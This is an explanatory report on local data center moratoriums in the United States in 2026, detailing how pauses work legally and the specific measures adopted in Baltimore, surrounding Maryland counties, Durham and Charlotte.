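# Local data center moratoriums in the United States, May 2026

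## What a data center moratorium is and how it works

A data center moratorium, also called a pause, is a temporary halt to new data centers. A city, county or township stops accepting or approving applications to build them, usually for six months to a year, while it writes rules for them. Local governments across the United States passed moratoriums in quick succession in May 2026. Denver's council voted unanimously to stop new zoning permits and site plans for a year, Bloomington and Normal in Illinois adopted six-month moratoriums, and Huron County, Michigan, adopted a three-year one, according to States Newsroom's *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* (2026). Charlotte and other places began the process that month and voted later.

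### What a data center asks of a place, and what it pays

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Most of the disputes in 2026 concern hyperscale data centers, very large ones that a developer usually builds for a single technology company. Their size is usually given in megawatts (MW), a rate of electricity use. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito 2026), a survey of local moratoriums and the state law behind them, describes single buildings of 250,000 square feet or more that draw 200 to 400 watts per square foot. At 400 watts per square foot, a 250,000-square-foot building needs 100 MW around the clock, and a campus may hold several such buildings. The developers of "Project West" in Troup County, Georgia, wanted nearly 600 MW on 513 acres.

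Utilities and regulators treat a customer that big separately, as a large load, because serving it can require new substations, transmission lines and power plants. Residents worry that other ratepayers, the customers who pay the utility's regulated charges, will have to cover the cost.

The servers turn electricity into heat, which many sites remove with water. Bommarito estimates that a large facility uses 300,000 to 500,000 gallons a day and the biggest campuses several million. Cooling equipment hums day and night. Many of the backup generators kept for grid failures burn fossil fuels and pollute the air, according to a guide to the local debates by the Baltimore television station WMAR. All of these numbers are uncertain. Published estimates vary widely, which the think tank Brookings attributes to companies keeping their operating data private.

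In return, the locality gets mostly tax revenue. Construction brings temporary work, but a finished hyperscale site may employ only 50 to 150 people, by Bommarito's figures, and some governments have accepted fewer. Anne Arundel County, Maryland, has offered tax breaks since 2022 to data centers that invest $10 million and create at least 10 jobs. Such breaks reduce the revenue that made the project attractive. One person quoted in *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments, called incentives necessary for data centers but warned governments not to "give away the store".

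### From a proposal to new rules

A moratorium usually follows a proposal for a data center, or fear that one is coming. In DeKalb County, Georgia, just east of Atlanta, a developer proposed a data center campus on about 95 acres in Ellenwood. The county commissioners responded in July 2025 with a 100-day moratorium, citing diesel exhaust, water demand, stormwater, noise and the chance of higher electric rates.

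A vote like this often follows from a gap in the zoning code, the local law that divides a place into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Many codes are older than hyperscale data centers and do not mention them. If the wording for an industrial district is loose enough, a data center may be permitted by right, which means that staff issue the permit if the developer meets the written standards, and no elected body gets a discretionary vote. Moratorium Nation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on the website for Bommarito's data, describes local governments as having two choices, to approve under inadequate rules or to pause and write better ones. This is roughly accurate where data centers are already permitted by right, but where a developer needs a rezoning, the council can also refuse it.

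Some governments prefer to adopt a moratorium before anyone applies to build a data center. Counties "need time to get their zoning ordinances or the regulations up to date", Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester said in Inside Climate News' *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*.

A local government normally gives public notice and holds a hearing before it votes on a moratorium. Most states require a newspaper notice 10 to 30 days ahead, though some let a council act first in an emergency and hold the hearing within 60 days. Hearings can be very large for the size of the place; nearly 900 people came to one in Monroe County, Georgia. A court can throw out a moratorium over a missed notice or the wrong kind of document. Most states require an ordinance, which is a full local law, while Georgia accepts a simple resolution.

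A moratorium takes effect once the vote passes, and its wording determines what it covers. DeKalb's barred staff from accepting new applications and from granting or denying permits, but data centers already operating lawfully continued to run. Other moratoriums stop only building permits, or only rezonings. Bommarito found no definition of a data center in 59 percent of the 348 moratorium texts he analyzed, so a developer could argue that its project is a "server farm" and isn't covered.

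The local government then conducts the study that legally justifies the pause. Staff look at how other places regulate data centers, check whether the local water system and grid could serve one, and draft amendments to the zoning code. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) lists the usual subjects, including setbacks (how far a building must stand from the property line), generator noise, the placement of substations, construction traffic and who pays for grid improvements. White County, Indiana, ended its moratorium with rules that limit generator tests to between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., require water studies and guarantee the property values of nearby homeowners for 20 years. About a third of the texts in Bommarito's sample contain no stated plan to study anything, and judges disapprove of a pause during which officials did nothing.

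Moratoriums in Georgia have had a range of outcomes. Social Circle stopped applications for 90 days in September 2025, extended the pause once, and in January 2026 replaced it with a permanent requirement for a special permit. The 90-day pauses in Douglas and Troup counties appear to have expired, with no new rules on record. DeKalb County extended its moratorium twice, to June 2026, while it worked on tiered zoning classes.

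Some moratoriums expire on a fixed date or when the local government adopts new rules, whichever comes first. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause in under five weeks. Other moratoriums are extended. Bommarito counted 17 extensions among 98 moratoriums, a share that was likely to grow because many of the pauses were still in their first term. Baltimore County's council added a year to its moratorium in September 2026 (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*).

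The rules that a government writes during a moratorium may matter more to a developer than the delay. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, points out that those rules will govern projects long after the pause ends.

### Pauses, bans and conditional uses

A ban forbids data centers in a jurisdiction, or in all its zones, until it is repealed. Harford County, Maryland, went straight to a ban. County Executive Bob Cassilly saw no reason for a moratorium because the county had already studied the question and concluded that it could not power hyperscale centers, States Newsroom reported. That is a fair reason to skip a moratorium if its purpose is to study the question. In September 2026, Anne Arundel County's council voted unanimously for a 15-month moratorium instead of an outright ban and did not restrict expansions of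 existing data centers, according to Gellman (2026), in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*.

A moratorium can also lead to a ban. Monterey Park, California, began with a 45-day pause, and its voters approved a ban by a wide margin in June 2026.

A government can instead keep data centers legal but end automatic approval. If the code makes them a conditional use (some codes say "special use" or "special exception"), officials review each project and can attach conditions or refuse it. This is a permanent change to the code, and it doesn't stop any projects until it is adopted. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, took more than a year to make the change. Moratoriums also often lead to conditional-use rules. A Baltimore bill of September 2026 would require a conditional-use permit, with a health equity assessment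 in the application, according to CBS News' *Baltimore residents push back on proposed data center bill* (2026).

Researchers often count moratoriums, bans and other limits together as "restrictions", so their totals are hard to interpret without knowing which measures they include. Melissa Birchard, in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, calls moratoriums a "blunt policy instrument" but sorts them into three types by goal.

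Developers tend to see less difference between a moratorium and a ban. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* quotes one person as saying that a moratorium "might as well be a ban" given how fast the industry wants to build. That seems too strong for a 90-day pause, but a year's delay at one site could well lead a company choosing among several to build elsewhere.

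The law treats temporary moratoriums differently from permanent bans. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that pauses on development around Lake Tahoe, totaling about 32 months, did not automatically require the government to compensate landowners, because the pauses were temporary. A moratorium that a council keeps renewing without making progress on the rules starts to lose that protection.

### Where a town gets the power

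Local governments in the United States get their zoning power from state enabling statutes, which also set its limits, so the same moratorium can be lawful in one state and void in another. Under a doctrine called Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers the state grants it, expressly or by necessary implication, while under home rule it can do what the state has not forbidden. Many states mix the two and give cities more freedom than townships or counties.

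At least thirteen states have statutes that explicitly authorize moratoriums, often requiring a time limit and written reasons. In most other states, local officials rely on their general zoning power or on the "police power" to protect public health, safety and welfare. If someone sues, a court decides whether that authority is sufficient.

The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Virginia have said that the general power to zone is not enough to authorize a moratorium, which is why Loudoun County, Virginia, changed its zoning instead. Texas counties generally lack even zoning power. According to Stateline's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026), when Hood County, Texas, considered a moratorium, a state senator wrote that it had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action, and the commissioners rejected the proposal.

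A state legislature can also preempt local governments, meaning it passes a law that takes the decision away from them. West Virginia did so in 2025 for data center projects that the state certifies.

All this affects where moratoriums appear. Bommarito's inventory has 35 entries for Ohio, 34 for Michigan and none for Virginia, despite the amount of data center construction there. A state may have no moratoriums because nobody there objects to data centers, or because opponents have had to use other tools.

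### Projects already under way

A moratorium often does not stop projects already in development. Some can continue because the developer has a vested right, meaning a legal right to proceed under the rules in force when it applied, received a permit or spent money relying on a permit. States differ on which of these events counts. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer is suing, arguing that it spent more than $11 million on a 750 MW project after a county permit confirmed that the use was allowed by right, according to WilmerHale. If a court agrees that the developer has a vested right, the county's moratorium cannot remove it.

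Other projects avoid a moratorium through an exemption, a clause in the moratorium itself that excludes named, pending or small projects. LaGrange, Georgia, exempted one project by its address. Tulsa let major projects that were already pending go ahead.

Bommarito found a written exemption of any kind in only 22.7 percent of the texts, and only 4.6 percent exempted applications that developers had filed before the moratorium. The true shares may be somewhat higher, since he used a language model to extract the clauses and suspects that it missed some standard wording. A developer that already has its permits is fairly safe in most places, even if the moratorium doesn't mention them. Whether a developer with only a pending application is protected depends on the state's vesting law and on how carefully the moratorium was drafted, and several of the lawsuits have started over such applications.

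### From crypto mines to the spring of 2026

Bommarito's inventory, which includes some proposals and a few pauses on solar, wind and battery projects, has ten entries for 2018. These early cases had little to do with AI. Most are from Washington State, where local governments were halting cryptocurrency mines. These are buildings full of computers that earn digital coins by running calculations, which takes a lot of power. The inventory has few entries for the next several years, with one for 2022 and six each for 2023 and 2024. It has about 60 for 2025 and another 130 for the first four months of 2026.

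Moratoriums became more common as developers proposed AI campuses in places that had never dealt with a data center. Marshall County, Indiana, paused data centers for two years in February 2025, along with solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture. Douglas County, Georgia, adopted a 90-day pause in March. In August, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first cities to stop data centers for a year, and from November the pauses spread quickly through Michigan's townships.

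Officials had voters' support. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans said they would oppose an AI data center near them, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear power plant. The opposition also crossed party lines. Rural conservatives objected to the loss of farmland, and city progressives objected to the effect on the climate.

The figure usually given for May 2026, more than 60 local governments with moratoriums, comes from a tracker run by Interconnected Capital, a hedge fund that invests in technology. The fund built the tracker because it saw local opposition as a risk to the AI buildout. Its report *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* (2026) counted 37 active moratoriums at the end of March, all of them local and most for one year. By June 4 the number had passed 60, according to *Map Shows Where Data Center Bans Could Strike Next*, a Newsweek story in the Miami Herald.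 The figure is best read as a minimum, because the tracker relies heavily on local news and may miss a township that pauses data centers at a thinly attended meeting. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), which draws on official documents as well as news, already listed 148 moratoriums in force in April, most of them on data centers.

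## Maryland: Baltimore's one-year pause and the counties around it

Maryland had about 50 data centers in 2026, and neighboring Virginia had more than 600, according to FOX 5 DC's *Montgomery County considers 2-year data center moratorium bill*. By the end of September 2026, Baltimore and at least seven Maryland counties had paused or banned new data centers.

### Cohen's bill

City Council President Zeke Cohen introduced Baltimore's moratorium, Council Bill 26-0158, on March 23, 2026. It temporarily changes the zoning rules. According to the council agenda, copied in tldrgov's *Baltimore City Council* (2026), its purpose is "establishing a data center as a prohibited use Citywide", with a clause that later ends the prohibition.

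The news site The Banner reported that the most likely site for a large data center was vacant land at Baltimore Peninsula, a stalled development in South Baltimore. Its former developer had said in 2025 that data center companies were interested because the site had land and access to power. Few people noticed for months, until Bobby LaPin, a small-business owner, posted a video about what a data center there could do to energy bills. The video drew more than 160,000 views. LaPin was running in the June Democratic primary against the state senate president, Bill Ferguson, whose district includes the site.

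Ferguson had his own bill to bar data centers from Baltimore's tax increment financing districts, which use a development's future property taxes to pay for its infrastructure. Baltimore Peninsula is in one of these districts. He and other officials also pressed Baltimore Gas and Electric, the local utility, to pause a transmission project in South Baltimore that would have cost more than $500 million.

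Cohen said he wanted time to find out what data centers would cost the city, and that large users should pay for their own electrical infrastructure. He also cited Baltimore's history, saying in an article carried by ArcaMax that redlining (lenders' refusal of mortgages in Black neighborhoods) and disinvestment had left majority-Black areas with dirtier air, more asthma and fewer trees.

Some of his allies thought a one-year pause was too slow. The Community Law Center, a nonprofit that represents neighborhood groups, supported the bill but had been drafting permanent rules with Councilwoman Odette Ramos since December. Its draft would confine data centers to industrial zones and require approval from the city's zoning appeals board. *Trying to get in front of an issue that's dogged him* (Shen, 2026) reports that one of the center's lawyers wrote that the center saw no value in another year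 of study. The center also represents residents who fear that an AI institute at Johns Hopkins University will become a data center, though the university has repeatedly denied that it will.

Overs and Longo de Freitas (2026) reported in *Johns Hopkins gets $9 million for new data center* that Hopkins won approval for a smaller computing project, a 25,000-square-foot center in East Baltimore, while the council was weighing the moratorium. The center would need 5 to 10 MW by Bommarito's figures for power use per square foot in hyperscale buildings, so the moratorium might not have stopped it anyway.

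### The 10 MW threshold

The bill as introduced defines a data center as all or part of a facility that stores, processes and distributes data remotely and is "capable of using 10 megawatts or more of electricity". The threshold applies to capacity, so the moratorium covers a center built to draw 12 MW even if it initially draws only 5 MW. Some accounts of the vote, including Baltimore Fishbowl (2026), give the threshold as 10 MW "annually", which confuses a rate with a yearly total. A building drawing 10 MW around the clock would use 87,600 megawatt-hours a year.

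At a committee hearing on May 7, the Baltimore Development Corporation, the city's economic development agency, asked the council to raise the threshold to 25 MW, the level in state law. Its representative Tom Whelley supported the policy but worried that the bill could also cover other projects that use a lot of power. Cohen replied that an amendment already limited the prohibition to data centers, according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Council considers data center moratorium*. The committee kept the threshold at 10 MW. Under a 25 MW threshold, a company could have built a 20 MW data center during the pause.

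### The vote and the study

The council passed the bill on Monday, May 11, although an NAACP statement (2026) puts the vote on May 13. Mayor Brandon Scott signed it in June as one of 29 bills (WCBM, *Mayor Scott signed 29 bills this week*, 2026).

The law also requires a nine-month study, due by March 2027, of how new data centers would affect the city's energy infrastructure, ratepayers, economy, environment and public health. The Department of Planning will conduct the study, according to CCAN Action Fund's *Data Center Moratorium Bill Passes Baltimore City Council*. If the one-year pause runs from the mayor's signature, the council will have about three months to turn the findings into rules.

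Climate groups, religious groups and the Baltimore-based NAACP supported the moratorium. The Community Law Center and the Baltimore Development Corporation raised objections but shared its aim. Industry groups and unions made their case in the counties, where developers were considering specific sites.

Supporters wanted different things from the study. Cohen spoke of finding "guardrails" for the technology. An organizer quoted in Food & Water Watch's *Baltimore City Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026) said the city should use the study to decide whether data centers could coexist with residents' needs at all. This difference became public in August.

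### Conditional use or a ban

Councilmember Phylicia Porter's Bill 26-0174 would make data centers a conditional use and require a health equity assessment, public input and a council vote for each project. Porter presented it to the city's Planning Commission on August 27. She feared that the federal government would challenge the moratorium and leave Baltimore with no rules, according to WMAR's *Debate over data centers returns to Baltimore City as neighbors oppose legislation*. "We are fully unprotected at this point," she said. That was an exaggeration, since the moratorium was in force, but it ends automatically and the city will need something to replace it.

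Residents who opposed the bill wanted a full ban. They saw any approval process, however strict, as a sign that the council considered data centers inevitable. One compared the bill to letting in only "the right vampires" and asked why the city couldn't just have none (Alvarez, 2026, *Baltimore residents fight City Council over controversial data center bill*). Others thought it was too early to write rules because the planners hadn't finished their study.

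Porter also presented her bill as a way to block unwanted projects, so the two sides were closer than the argument suggests. But her bill would let a future council approve a data center by an ordinary vote, whereas a ban would require the council to change the law first.

The Planning Commission declined to support the bill but agreed that the city's study should include a health equity assessment. A council committee scheduled a hearing for September 24. *What we learned this week about Baltimore's plans for data centers* (Opilo, 2026) reports that the council was still weighing the new rules a day later.

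### The counties

The counties' measures differ in length and in what they cover.

| County | Measure | Adopted | Expected end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore County | Moratorium, extended once | February 2026, extended September 22 | End of 2027 |
| Harford | Ban | June 2026 | None |
| Prince George's | Two-year moratorium | Summer 2026 | Summer 2028 |
| Montgomery | 18-month moratorium, for centers of 25 MW or more | July 28, 2026 | Early 2028 |
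| Anne Arundel | 15-month moratorium | September 21, 2026 | Around the end of 2027 |

Baltimore County, which surrounds the city on three sides but has its own government, passed a law in 2024 allowing data centers in two corners of the county. Then a developer proposed converting a vacant Social Security building in Woodlawn, in a majority-minority area, into a 150 MW data center. Councilman Pat Young, whose district includes the site, said council members had not understood in 2024 how much water and power a data center would need. The council passed his moratorium unanimously.

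The developer's lawyer, the Maryland Tech Council (an industry group) and labor unions all asked for a shorter pause. An amendment to end it on August 30 failed 5–2, The Banner reported. Nobody had applied for a permit at Woodlawn before the vote, which probably weakens any claim to a vested right.

In July, county staff recommended keeping data centers away from homes, schools, parks and day cares, according to WMAR's *Report on data centers in Baltimore County recommends strict regulations*. The original pause could not run past January 1, 2027. The extension leaves the rules to a largely new council, which grows from seven seats to nine after the 2026 election.

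In Montgomery County, outside Washington, the County Council's *Zoning Text Amendment (ZTA) 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026), introduced on January 20, would have allowed data centers as a conditional use in certain zones. Council member Evan Glass then proposed a six-month pause in Bill 19-26. His colleague Will Jawando introduced a competing two-year pause, Bill 24-26, on May 12, according to MoCo Monitor's *Two-Year Data Center Building Permit Moratorium Introduced* (2026).

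Glass and Jawando were both running for county executive. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers wrote in *Written Testimony Expedited Bill 19-26* (2026) that Glass's bill had "primary day, June 23rd, written all over it". The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told FOX 5 DC that Jawando's bill would signal to companies that they were not welcome in the county, now or later, and would probably send them to its neighbors.

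On June 12, before the council acted, County Executive Marc Elrich ordered the permitting department to stop accepting and processing data center applications for six months because the county had no rules specific to data centers (WTOP, 2026). The order delayed a campus planned by Atmosphere Data Centers, a California company, at a former coal-fired power plant in Dickerson. Atmosphere appealed in July, arguing that Elrich had exceeded his authority.

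In a July 15 memo, *Data Center Legislation*, council leaders Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles (2026) called for the council to put the pause into law and prohibit hyperscale data centers in every zone. The council's economic development committee settled on 18 months as a compromise. The full council passed the 18-month pause 11–0 on July 28, according to MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*. It did so by lengthening the six-month pause in Glass's bill, and did not adopt the two-year proposal.

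Atmosphere had told the council that it would spend more than $70 million on an electrical substation, at no cost to taxpayers or ratepayers, but its Dickerson project did not get an exemption. The project has to wait because the moratorium covers projects without building permits. "They can't appeal it," Council President Natali Fani-González told The Banner. Atmosphere's argument about the executive's powers is much weaker against a law that the council passed after public hearings, but a developer can still sue over such a law.

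Montgomery County's zoning amendment was originally meant to allow data centers, but it now prohibits large ones. The July memo describes the prohibition as an interim measure until later rules are adopted, and gives no end date. Hyperscale centers may therefore remain illegal in the county after early 2028 if the council has not finished those rules by then.

Prince George's County has the longest pause in the state. A proposal to turn the closed Landover Mall into a hyperscale data center drew protests, and in 2025 the county paused such projects and set up a task force. The task force's report (Prince George's County Planning Department, 2025) made 14 recommendations and concluded that data centers could significantly expand the county's economic base if the county regulated them properly.

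The council nevertheless voted for two more years. Its chair, Krystal Oriadha, wanted a full ban and told Inside Climate News that two years was what her colleagues could agree on. She also said a county could do little about electricity bills, because residents already pay for data centers in Virginia on the same regional grid.

Harford County's executive, Bob Cassilly, proposed a data center ban in early May and signed it in June, making Harford the first Maryland county with one, according to The Daily Record (2026). He claimed the county could not power hyperscale centers, which may well be true with its current lines and substations. But that is a weaker reason for a ban with no end date, since utilities can build more of both and Maryland already imports about 40 percent of its electricity.

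Anne Arundel's pause is milder. Because it exempts expansions, sites such as the 109,455-square-foot Sandy Farms Data Center in Severn can still grow.

Frederick and Carroll counties also adopted pauses. Charles County planners postponed a decision on data center zoning in May, after one of them asked whether to wait for the state's study, according to The BayNet's *Planning Commission Delays Action On Data Center Zoning In Charles County*.

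### What the state did

A bill for a statewide pause stalled in a House committee in February. The legislature instead passed the Utility RELIEF Act in April, in the final minutes of its session (Inside Climate News, *Maryland Passes Energy Bill That Delivers Short-Term Relief*). Governor Wes Moore signed it in May (S&P Global, 2026).

The Act mainly concerns who pays the grid costs of data centers. It lowers the threshold for separate large-load electricity rates from 100 MW of demand to 25 MW, according to the Maryland Tech Council (2026), and makes data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Food & Water Watch objected that the Act encourages new gas and nuclear plants. The Act's incentive for data centers to use clean energy will not start until December 2027, according to Green America's *Important Progress on AI Data Centers in Maryland*.

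One clause of the Maryland General Assembly's *Utility RELIEF (Reducing Energy Load Inflation for Everyday Families) Act* prohibits data centers in certain Baltimore development districts. This looks like Ferguson's proposal. If those districts include Baltimore Peninsula, a data center there would be illegal even without the council's pause.

The Act also creates a registry of large loads, starting in January 2027. State senator Katie Fry Hester, who wrote the data center provisions, said it would list energy and water use and expose "phantom load", the inflated demand created when developers file the same request in several places. The state will publish the data only in aggregate, so residents probably won't be able to look up individual sites. S&P Global reported that lawmakers had failed to create a registry, but it may have been referring to a separate bill that stayed in committee.

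In December 2025, Maryland legislators overrode Moore's veto of a law ordering a state study of data centers' impact, according to Route Fifty's *In 2026, more data center regulations could be coming in Maryland* (2026). Two state agencies and the University of Maryland's business school were to examine the environmental, energy and economic effects, with a final report due on September 1, 2026. It is unclear from public reporting whether the report came out on time or what it found. Montgomery's council had been counting on the report to help write permanent rules.

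David Lapp, who represents residential ratepayers as Maryland's People's Counsel, told Inside Climate News that each delayed project gives regulators more time to protect households. The state's Public Service Commission is still writing rules on how data centers share the cost of local power lines, and federal regulators have ordered grid operators to propose reforms for transmission and other costs. Lapp's argument for delay is good but limited, because a pause in Maryland does not restrain new demand in Virginia.

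In September Moore signed an executive order that sets up a task force, a public dashboard and a standardized review process for data centers, according to CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*. The order is unlikely to override the local pauses. Counties have authority over land use and noise, as Hester pointed out in July, and can set tougher limits than the state.

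## North Carolina: Durham's 60 days and Charlotte's 150

North Carolina has a state statute on moratoriums, which largely explains what Durham and Charlotte did in 2026. Durham's council wanted to stop data centers for two years but adopted a 60-day moratorium in early May. Charlotte's council refused to schedule a hearing in April, then voted unanimously in June for a 150-day moratorium. Both cities later extended their moratoriums into 2027.

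### What the statute requires

The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* lets local governments pause "any development approval required by law", unless the purpose is to write new rules for housing. It sets no maximum length, but the pause must be reasonable given the conditions that prompted it and can't last longer than the government needs to address them.

For a moratorium of 60 days or less, a council must hold a hearing and publish a newspaper notice at least seven days ahead. For a longer moratorium, or an extension that takes the total past 60 days, it must follow the fuller notice and hearing rules that apply to zoning changes. Charlotte's staff said in a June 1 presentation that this means two weeks' notice (City of Charlotte, 2026).

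The ordinance must contain four statements. The first describes the problem and explains why alternatives to a moratorium would be inadequate. The second lists the approvals the council is pausing and explains how the pause will help. The third gives an end date and the reasons for it. The fourth is a schedule of what officials will do in the meantime. Many moratoriums elsewhere have no schedule, but in North Carolina leaving it out would give a developer good grounds to sue.

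A moratorium does not apply to a project that has a valid building permit, an approved site-specific vesting plan or a complete application for a special use permit. It also does not apply where a developer has spent substantial sums in good faith after an earlier approval. The city can hold other complete applications during the pause, but once it resumes processing, the state's "permit choice" rule entitles the developer to a review under the rules in force when the developer applied.

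A council can extend a moratorium only if it has taken all the "reasonable and feasible" steps it promised and new facts justify more time. Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it, and the case gets an expedited hearing. The local government then has to show that it complied with the statute, according to the UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button*.

A separate law limits the zoning changes a council can make during a moratorium. In 2024 the legislature barred local governments from "down-zoning" land, or reducing what an owner may build there, without the owner's written consent. If a zone already allows data centers by right, the council can't remove them from the permitted uses without the consent of the affected owners. A North Carolina city can therefore stop new data centers for a year much more easily than it can keep them out afterward.

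### Why Durham's first pause was so short

Durham had no large data center project to stop, but a city memo cited growing interest from data center and cryptocurrency companies in nearby counties that could spread to Durham. Councilmember Nate Baker, working with a coalition of community groups, proposed a 24-month moratorium, which would have been the longest in the state.

On May 4 the council voted unanimously for a 60-day moratorium on data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mines. More than 40 people spoke and none opposed a moratorium, according to Sound Rivers' *Unanimous vote for Durham data center moratorium* (2026), an account by a river protection group whose staff testified. Several speakers were disappointed that it would be so short. Mimi Kessler, a retiree active in local housing disputes, called 60 days "window dressing", the newspaper INDY Week reported.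 Council member Shanetta Burris agreed that it was too short.

Sound Rivers attributes the late change to a rule in the city's development ordinance that capped moratoriums at 12 months, so the council could not adopt 24. According to INDY Week, the council stopped at two months because the joint city-county planning commission had not reviewed the proposal. Durham's Unified Development Ordinance let a short-term moratorium skip that review, but not a longer one. The council adopted the short pause that night and used the time to prepare a longer one.

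On June 15, the council extended the moratorium to 12 months, through May 2027. It also removed the 12-month cap from the ordinance, according to the Haw River Assembly's *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption*, so local rules now allow a longer pause, though the state's test for extensions still applies. Nearby Hillsborough also adopted a 60-day moratorium on May 27 and then proposed extending it to May 27, 2027.

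### The county's 100,000-square-foot exemption

The city's pause does not apply outside the city limits. Baker thought this mattered little, because a hyperscale data center needs water and would have to join the city to get it. But he made an exception for Research Triangle Park, a technology campus with about 400 companies and most of the area's data centers.

A week after the city's June vote, Durham County's commissioners changed the development ordinance to allow longer pauses, and INDY Week reported that they could vote on a moratorium as early as July 13. They voted on August 24, after hearing from more than 60 people, according to the county's *Board of County Commissioners Regular Session Highlights from August 24, 2026* (2026). The nine-month moratorium passed 4–1 and ends in May 2027, as does the city's.

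Almost all the speakers objected to the county's exemption for data centers under 100,000 square feet that use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water, and have no diesel backup generators. The foundation that runs Research Triangle Park had asked for the exemption, and the Durham Chamber of Commerce supported it. In *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Deputy County Manager Maurice Jones said the board had considered stopping all data centers but worried about companies that needed small ones for their own work.

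A moratorium without an exemption would have applied to small facilities as well as the hyperscale campuses that residents feared. Officials had a list of 14 confirmed data centers in the county, most of them built before 2000, and only three were larger than 100,000 square feet, according to INDY Week. One belongs to a company that makes educational tests and is about 5,500 square feet. The city's exemption was narrower, covering only small server rooms that are incidental to another permitted use.

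The Haw River Assembly, a watershed group, called floor area a poor proxy for a data center's effect on a river, since water use depends on power and cooling design. Its example was a 99,000-square-foot building with evaporative cooling, which would not qualify for the exemption because the exemption requires a closed loop. The group's point about power is stronger. By Bommarito's figures for hyperscale buildings, 100,000 square feet could draw 20 to 40 MW, two to four times the threshold in Baltimore's moratorium. The group also warned that a developer could divide a campus into several buildings, each just under the limit.

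Commissioner Nida Allam cast the only vote against the moratorium, because of the exemption. She persuaded her colleagues to ask companies about their water use, fuel consumption and fuel source, though it is uncertain how far the county can enforce this. County attorney Larissa Williamson said in WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (2026) that the county had no power over electricity use and no obvious way to check what a company certified.

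Durham's planners have had trouble identifying data centers because the development ordinance has no category for them. Developers instead got approval for "flex warehouse" or light industrial space and then filled it with servers. Planning director Sara Young told the commissioners that her department had no record of the change for some sites. Since the city's moratorium, application forms have included a question about whether the property will be a data center.

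Residents returned on September 8 to ask for a stricter pause (Coffey, 2026, *Durham residents call for stricter data center pause*). The commissioners had little time left to debate it, because the county expected draft permanent rules by December and planned to start adopting them in January 2027. At a meeting on November 4, city and county leaders favored a public review for each new data center but had not agreed on size limits or on how to treat smaller facilities, such as those of hospital systems (Platt, 2026, *Durham Weighs Data Center Rules and Size Limits*). The exemption may therefore come up again in the debate over the permanent rules.

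### Charlotte changes its mind

Charlotte had much larger projects to consider. Two hyperscale campuses were already under way, and several zoning districts allow data centers without council approval. But the dispute began over a small project. American Tower, a telecommunications company, runs a wireless tower and a small data storage facility on 58 acres near the Reedy Creek Nature Preserve in east Charlotte. It asked for a rezoning to add a data center of up to 40,000 square feet. After a public backlash, the company asked the city to move its April hearing to May 18 (Turner, 2026, *Company behind controversial new data center in east Charlotte pushes back*).

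In late April council member Dimple Ajmera, who lives near the site, moved to hold a public hearing on data centers. State law required a hearing before the council could adopt a pause longer than 60 days. The vote was 5–5 with one member absent. Mayor Vi Lyles, who votes only to break ties, voted no. She told the council she wasn't comfortable discussing the matter without research, according to Government Technology's *Charlotte, N.C., Mayor's Vote Chills Data Center Moratorium*.

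The members who sided with her did not reject a moratorium outright. Ed Driggs said the council didn't know what projects were in the pipeline. Kimberly Owens said a moratorium "really sends a message" and that she did not know enough to send one. These are fair reasons to delay a moratorium, but a hearing would not have committed the council to anything, so they are weak reasons to refuse to hold one.

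Two weeks later, on May 11, the council reversed itself and set a hearing for May 26. At that meeting, staff presented the information Driggs had asked for about projects in the pipeline. They estimated that one project could use 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* (2026).

About 50 people protested outside the government center before the hearing, some carrying pages of a petition with nearly 6,000 signatures against American Tower's project. Thirty-six people signed up to speak, and all but five supported a moratorium, according to Bisnow's *Charlotte Locals Speak Out Against Data Centers*.

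Supporters raised concerns about water, power, noise and heat. Brandon Jones, the Catawba Riverkeeper, said data centers could commit too much of the region's water and leave the region less able to cope with drought. Kasey Moraveck of the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the city to treat hyperscale data centers as a new industrial use that needs a special use permit, so that the public would get a hearing even when a project needed no rezoning. One resident wanted the council to rescind approvals for data centers under construction, but the state statute would not allow a moratorium to do that.

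Opponents of the moratorium argued that data centers were becoming critical infrastructure and that residents were applying fears about hyperscale centers to much smaller ones. The second argument was fair in the case of American Tower, whose project was far smaller than a hyperscale center. The opponents also cited the down-zoning law. The crowd booed and shouted over them, according to Public Radio East's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026).

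REBIC (2026), a trade group for real estate and building companies, raised a more detailed legal objection in a June 5 letter. It warned that the permit choice rule made it illegal to freeze pending applications. That goes further than the statute, which describes what happens to such applications "when permit processing resumes" and so implies that a city can hold them. The group also called the pause a back-door attempt at down-zoning. The moratorium statute prohibits only pauses for writing housing rules, so this argument depends on how a court would read the 2024 law. But REBIC was probably right that a moratorium would not let the city remove data centers from zones that already allow them.

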